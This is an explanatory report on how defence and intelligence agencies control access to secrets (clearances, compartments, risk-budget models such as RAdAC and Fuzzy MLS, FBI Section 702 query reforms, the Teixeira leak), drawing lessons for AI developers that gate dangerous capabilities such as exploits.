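Defence and intelligence agencies do most of their checking by vetting people before they see anything secret, whereas hospitals mostly give staff access and check afterwards. AI developers' restricted-access programmes also rely heavily on vetting, so the agencies' record is a useful guide to what vetting can achieve.

### Clearances, labels and compartments

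The US government labels a document by the damage its disclosure could do to national security. Confidential means damage, Secret means serious damage, and Top Secret means exceptionally grave damage. A *clearance* is a decision, usually after a background investigation, to trust a person with information up to one of these levels. A *compartment* is a group of secrets, such as everything about one spying method, that only people on a particular list may see.

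In the 1970s David Bell and Leonard LaPadula turned these practices into a formal model. One label *dominates* another if its level is at least as high and it includes all the other's compartments. The model has two main rules:

- No reading up: a user may read a document only if the user's label dominates the document's.
- No writing down: a user, or a program working for the user, may write to a document only if the document's label dominates the user's.

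Take an analyst with the label "Secret, Submarines":

| Document | Label | Read? | Write? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canteen menu | Unclassified | Yes | No |
| Patrol schedule | Secret, Submarines | Yes | Yes |
| Codebook | Secret, Codes | No | No |
| Submarine war plan | Top Secret, Submarines | No | Yes |

The second rule, the ban on writing down, protects against programs that leak secrets. It seems odd because it stops the analyst from editing a menu but not from adding to a war plan that the analyst can't read. Suppose the analyst opens a game with hidden code that tries to copy the patrol schedule into the menu, where anyone can read it. The ban stops the copy, even though the analyst has done nothing dishonest and the game has read only what the analyst may read.

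An AI developer could apply the first rule to its restricted capabilities, but it couldn't apply the second to an exploit that has already reached the hospital's computers.

### Need-to-know

A computer can check both Bell-LaPadula rules by comparing labels, but a person has to judge case by case whether a cleared reader needs the information.

In practice, the person who holds a document often decides whether a colleague needs to see it, and may find it awkward to refuse. The Moynihan Commission's *Rethinking Classification*, from a review of US government secrecy in the 1990s, noted that people had argued for decades about how far agencies followed the need-to-know principle. Computer networks were making the principle harder to enforce. Intelink, the intelligence agencies' private version of the internet, let a growing number of cleared staff see material they might not need.

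Agencies tried to solve the problem with more compartments. A compartment turns the judgement about need into a list of names that a guard or a computer can check. *Classification Management*, a chapter of the Joint Security Commission's 1994 report, describes how officials in the 1980s moved more and more information into compartments because the ordinary system couldn't limit which cleared people saw it. According to the chapter, the intelligence agencies still had over 300 compartments after cutting them from more than 800. The Defense Department also had over 100 special access programmes, many with their own compartments.

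Each programme manager could set their own security rules. In one case, two military services and the Energy Department were working on the same technology. One service classified it Top Secret and protected it with deadly force. The other classified it Secret and restricted it to a tightly controlled list of readers, while the Energy Department let cleared staff decide whom to tell. The three managers knew about each other's programmes but refused to agree on a common standard.

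Compartments are also coarse, because someone on the access list can usually see everything inside, and staff have to protect all of it, including the parts that don't matter. One general compared protecting everything to using a hundred players to guard every blade of grass on a baseball field when four could protect home plate.

AI developers' tiers are much simpler, but developers face the same pressure to add another whenever one turns out to admit somebody who shouldn't have a particular capability. If its biology, security and cloud teams each add tiers separately, a developer could end up with several different rules for the same request.

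### Too many secrets

The Moynihan Commission concluded that agencies classified more than national security required, largely because officials gave more weight to the benefits of secrecy than to its drawbacks. Their incentives probably make this worse, because an official may be investigated for releasing something harmful but is unlikely to face consequences for classifying something harmless.

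Overclassification also weakens protection for the secrets that matter because, as Justice Potter Stewart put it, "when everything is classified, then nothing is classified", and people stop taking the labels seriously.

Overclassification has proved hard to fix. The Joint Security Commission wanted to replace the three classification levels with a single level with two degrees of protection. The Moynihan Commission found no evidence that changing the number of levels would reduce classification. Nearly three decades after the first of these reviews, a working group was still asking in *Over-classification* (2023) how bad the problem was and how to solve it.

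A developer that blocks nearly all biology questions to be safe is making a similar choice, with similar incentives. But it gets better feedback because angry customers complain quickly, and Anthropic could retrain Fable's biology classifier within a few months of release.

### JASON's proposal to ration risk

In 2004 JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, studied the classification system for the Defense Department. Secrecy News' *JASON Panel Calls for "Radical Change" of Classification System* (2004) quotes its conclusion that classification, clearances and access protection were "broken". Some military users avoided the system by treating pictures from Predator drones in Iraq as unclassified and protecting them with improvised practices. Others gave documents too low a classification so that they could carry them between meetings.

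JASON thought that agencies were wrong to minimise risk. It proposed that they decide how many secrets the country could tolerate losing each year, then share as much information as possible without exceeding that limit.

Each transaction needs its own price, because the risk of sharing a document depends on how it is shared. The Washington Times (2004) reported JASON's example that showing a document once to a cleared person on a secure screen is less risky than handing over a paper copy. The suggested unit was a token, equal to the risk of letting an average person with a Secret clearance view one document on a screen for one day. If a paper copy cost 20 tokens (an invented price), a commander with 1,000 tokens could allow 1,000 one-day viewings or hand out 50 copies. In a crisis, headquarters could issue more tokens.

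William Leonard, who oversaw the classification system, broadly agreed with the criticism but pointed out that changes after September 2001 already let agencies share secrets with unauthorised people in an emergency. JASON's complaint was that nobody could adjust this flexibility by degrees.

A more basic problem with the tokens was that JASON gave no method for calculating what each one should cost. Two later projects tried to supply one.

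### When need outweighs risk

*Risk Adaptable Access Control (RAdAC)* (McGraw, 2009) describes an access control system developed at the National Security Agency (NSA). The system estimates the security risk of each request from factors such as the reader's trustworthiness, the sensitivity of the information and how well it is protected. It estimates the operational need from the reader's role and how much the mission depends on the information. Under the older rules, a lack of need could only keep people out, but in this system a strong enough need can also let them in.

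In an example with invented numbers, risk and need are each scored from 0 to 100. Policy sets the normal risk limit at 30 and the absolute limit at 70. An ordinary request requires a need score of at least 20, while a request above the normal risk limit requires at least 80.

| Request | Risk | Need | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| An analyst wants a report for an assigned task | 20 | 40 | Permit |
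| The analyst is only curious | 20 | 5 | Refuse |
| An uncleared guide wants a map for a routine patrol | 50 | 40 | Refuse |
| The guide wants the map while the patrol is under fire | 50 | 90 | Permit |
| The guide wants a list of informants while under fire | 85 | 90 | Refuse |

An undated paper on the same model, *Risk-Adaptable Access Control (RAdAC)*, would sometimes let need override risk, however severe. McGraw's absolute limit seems wiser, because the system's score for need or risk could be badly wrong.

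The model also requires a source for the need score. The undated paper suggests using the reader's rank, location or unit, or asking a supervisor to confirm the need. The first three are ordinary attributes. A supervisor's confirmation is only as reliable as the supervisor's judgement, so the model doesn't remove the weakness in need-to-know.

### Fuzzy MLS in numbers

Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues (2007), in *Fuzzy Multi-Level Security*, worked out a price in much more detail. Their model, Fuzzy MLS, came from IBM and the Defense Department. It defines risk as an expected loss:

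    risk = value of the information × probability of disclosure

They assume that each step up in sensitivity multiplies the value by a constant, which is 10 in their example. They then calculate a "temptation index", T, which rises with the document's level and falls with the reader's clearance. A formula converts it into a probability, P₁, that the reader gives in to temptation and leaks. With ten levels and the settings in their example:

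    T  = 10^(document level − clearance level) / (11 − document level)
    P₁ = 1 / (1 + e^(3 − T))

For a reader with clearance level 4, this gives:

| Document level | Value | T | P₁ | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 4.8% | 48 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 0.14 | 5.4% | 540 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 1.67 | 20.9% | 20,900 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 20 | Nearly 100% | 1,000,000 |

Bell-LaPadula would permit the first two rows and refuse the others. Fuzzy MLS adds a band between free access and refusal. Suppose the organisation freely permits any risk up to 1,000 and refuses anything above 50,000. The reader can then open the level 5 document, but the system logs the access and deducts 19,900 (20,900 − 1,000) from the reader's risk budget. A budget of 60,000 would cover three such documents.

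A second probability, P₂, covers accidents such as a slip of the tongue. The organisation accepts more of this risk from people who really need the information, so need lowers P₂. Suppose the chance of a slip is 20% and the organisation accepts half of it for this reader:

    P₂ = 0.20 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.10
    P  = P₁ + P₂ − P₁P₂ = 0.209 + 0.10 − 0.021 ≈ 0.288

The level 5 document now has a risk of about 28,800, so a reader with only a moderate need pays more for it.

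Cheng and colleagues would evaluate what employees achieve with their budgets and reward those who get the most from the risk they take. They also suggest a market in which employees could sell risk they don't need. But results are usually easier to see than leaks, so an employee could take a bad risk, earn the reward and move to another job before anybody discovers the damage.

The risk estimates are also sensitive to the 3 in the formula, which is the temptation at which a leak becomes as likely as not. Changing it to 2 doubles the risk of the level 5 document to about 41,700, and changing it to 4 cuts the risk to about 8,800. The formula also never gives a probability below about 4.7%, even for the most trusted reader and the least sensitive document. If that were true and each reading were independent, somebody who read 100 documents would have a 99% chance of leaking at least one.

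Cheng and colleagues accept that their probabilities are guesses, but reply that every access policy is a guess about what people will do and that theirs at least makes the guess explicit. That is a good argument for using the numbers to rank requests, but it doesn't justify adding them up as if they measured the real expected damage.

### Why neither system spread

Neither model seems to have become the normal way of controlling classified information. IBM built Fuzzy MLS into System S, a prototype for analysing large streams of data. Gregory and Loscocco, two NSA researchers, found in *Using the Flask Security Architecture to Facilitate Risk Adaptable Access Controls* that commonly deployed computer systems couldn't reliably support the NSA's model. In the undated paper, they expected full implementation in "2016 and beyond". *Adaptive Authorization as a Second Line of Defense* (November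 2026) still discussed both models mainly as research.

The unsolved problems McGraw lists in an undated paper explain much of this. They include calculating risk in real time, determining operational need, measuring trust in people by means other than a clearance, and taking back access to information. McGraw also expected officials to object that giving secrets to uncleared people was illegal.

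It may not help that people who favour taking more risk are often vague about which risks. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2017) observed that they rarely give concrete examples of information that they would release but more cautious officials would classify. *Risk-based access control systems built on fuzzy inferences* also warns that a malicious user may do damage before anybody acts to limit it.

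A simpler version did reach the market. Many companies' sign-in systems now give each login a risk score based on its location, device and time of day, and require more proof of identity if the score is high. *Frictionless Authentication Systems* (2018) criticised such products for often relying on "meaningless user-defined risk thresholds".

### The FBI's written justifications

The FBI has tested whether making people write down their reasons improves their behaviour. Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad. Some of those foreigners write to Americans, so the FBI can find Americans' messages by searching what the agencies have collected.

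FBI staff may search only to find foreign intelligence. Each search must be reasonably tailored to that purpose and based on specific facts suggesting that it will succeed. This rule restricts searches by purpose, and it applies to vetted employees whom the FBI can train and discipline.

DOJ OIG's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025), from the Justice Department's inspector general, describes what happened:

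| Period | Rules and findings |
|---|---|
| 2016–2018 | Reviewers find a sharp rise in improper searches, and in 2018 the surveillance court rules that the FBI's procedures are unlawful in practice |
| 2019 | The FBI starts requiring a written justification for searches about Americans |
| 2020–2021 | Reviewers still find significant violations |
| 2021–2022 | The FBI requires approval in advance for sensitive searches, changes its software and improves training |
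| 2024 | Congress requires a supervisor or lawyer to approve every search about an American in advance, and the Justice Department to audit each one within 180 days |

Many of the early violations came from staff who misunderstood the rule, and a person who misunderstands a rule can write a sincere justification for breaking it. Some staff also ran large batches of searches, so one mistake could produce many violations, as could one bad instruction to an AI agent.

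The best before-and-after figures cover the reforms of 2021 and 2022. HSToday reported that the FBI's internal auditors found 96% of searches compliant after the reforms, up 14 points from their first audit, so the error rate fell from about 18% to 4%. The auditors' office was created in 2020, so the 18% probably comes from a period when staff already had to write justifications.

The government's *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026) gives a compliance rate of 98.9% for reviewed searches about Americans since the 2024 law. That rate covers a narrower group of searches than the earlier audits did, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the improvement looks real. DOJ OIG found that most of the remaining violations were administrative mistakes such as typing errors.

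Written justifications probably contributed, since they give approvers and auditors something to check, but they were not enough on their own. Later changes required someone else to read the justification before the search, and required staff to opt in to including Section 702 data, which had been included by default. Staff who break the rules now immediately lose access to the raw data while someone reviews the case.

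The FBI also runs far fewer searches about Americans. The number fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, though The Record reported a rise to 7,413 in the year to November 2025. Several officials told the inspector general they were highly concerned that staff were failing to run searches they should run, and might miss a serious threat. The inspector general didn't investigate the cause. A developer should watch for honest users holding back in the same way, because a low rate of misuse may partly mean that they have given up asking.

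The latest evidence is incomplete. DOJ OIG had only one year of searches under the new law to review, and declined to conclude that the problems were over. PCLOB, the government's privacy oversight board, judged in 2026 that the reforms had helped so far but that it was too early to evaluate them fully. Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, although collection continues under an order that the surveillance court approved in March, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The court's March opinion remains secret. In November the privacy group EPIC sued to get the opinion, which it says is about "major compliance problems". If that description is right, the 98.9% figure gives too favourable a picture.

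### An insider whose colleagues noticed

Jack Teixeira was an airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard who maintained computer networks at an intelligence unit. His job gave him a Top Secret clearance and access to systems that held intelligence reports. His work didn't require him to read the reports, but he read them and shared hundreds of pages of secrets with people he knew on Discord, a chat service. The FBI arrested him in April 2023, and a court later sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

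His colleagues had seen warning signs. In September 2022 one of them saw him taking notes on classified intelligence, and supervisors told him to stop. In October they told him to stop looking deeply into intelligence subjects. In January 2023 someone again saw him reading material unrelated to his job.

The Air Force inspector general's report, published that December, found that some people in the unit had deliberately failed to report all they knew. If they had reported everything, security officials could probably have cut off his access months earlier. The report also criticised inconsistent guidance on what need-to-know meant. The Air Force disciplined 15 people.

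Checking Teixeira's identity, employer and clearance would not have kept him out, because all three were genuine. Automatically comparing his job with what he was reading might have caught him, but only if someone had a clear duty to act on the result, since his supervisors had already noticed the mismatch and left his access in place.

### Attribute rules at the Pentagon

The Defense Department has long wanted more flexible access rules. Around 2015, its documents described "dynamic access control" that would adapt quickly to new missions and partners. The upgrades listed for March 2015 were much more modest, such as synchronising the department's address lists.

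Attribute-based access control is now part of the US Department of Defense's move to *zero trust*, an approach in which the system keeps checking users and devices because being inside the network is not a reason to trust them. The department's 2022 strategy set a deadline of fiscal 2027 for the main parts of this move. Guidance from its chief information officer (DoD CIO, 2024) includes continuous checks on users and devices, and tags on data.

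Tagging may be the hardest part, because the department has decades of files to label. Existing files are often overclassified, so a system that copies their sensitivity labels will enforce the same mistakes faster.

Partner organisations may also disagree about which source of attributes is authoritative, as NIST's *A Survey of Access Control Models* (2009) warned. The department's strategies and guidance describe what it intends to do, so they are weak evidence of how many of its systems work this way.

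### Vetting employees and vetting strangers

A government can investigate a future analyst's debts, foreign contacts and criminal record. It then employs the analyst, often for years, and can prosecute one who leaks. A developer may know little about the hospital's engineer beyond a passport, an employer and some account activity. It has customers in many countries, and the worst it can do to most of them is close their accounts. Careful vetting and the threat of prison didn't stop Teixeira, so a developer should expect its own vetting to let more people through.

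The developer has some advantages. An analyst who reads a secret report has the whole report, whereas the hospital's engineer gets only the model's answers. The developer can also redesign its service without needing the agreement of dozens of agencies.

Access control for AI could start with the FBI's later reforms. For example, before an engineer at a hospital requests an exploit, the system could require a named colleague there to read the reason and approve it. A thief who had stolen the engineer's account would then need the colleague's as well. This wouldn't stop a front company, which could supply both people, but it would take an honest hospital only a few minutes for each exploit.

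The developer could also adopt the risk budget without its formula. The hospital's allowance of 200 requests treats every request alike. Suppose instead that the team had 200 points a month, and that examining a system used 2 points and an exploit used 20. The team could examine all 40 systems on its register for 80 points and have enough left for six exploits. A thief who wanted only exploits would get at most ten, compared with 200 under the original allowance. The point values would be guesses, but the developer would only have to rank the requests sensibly, and it could change the values whenever experience showed they were wrong.
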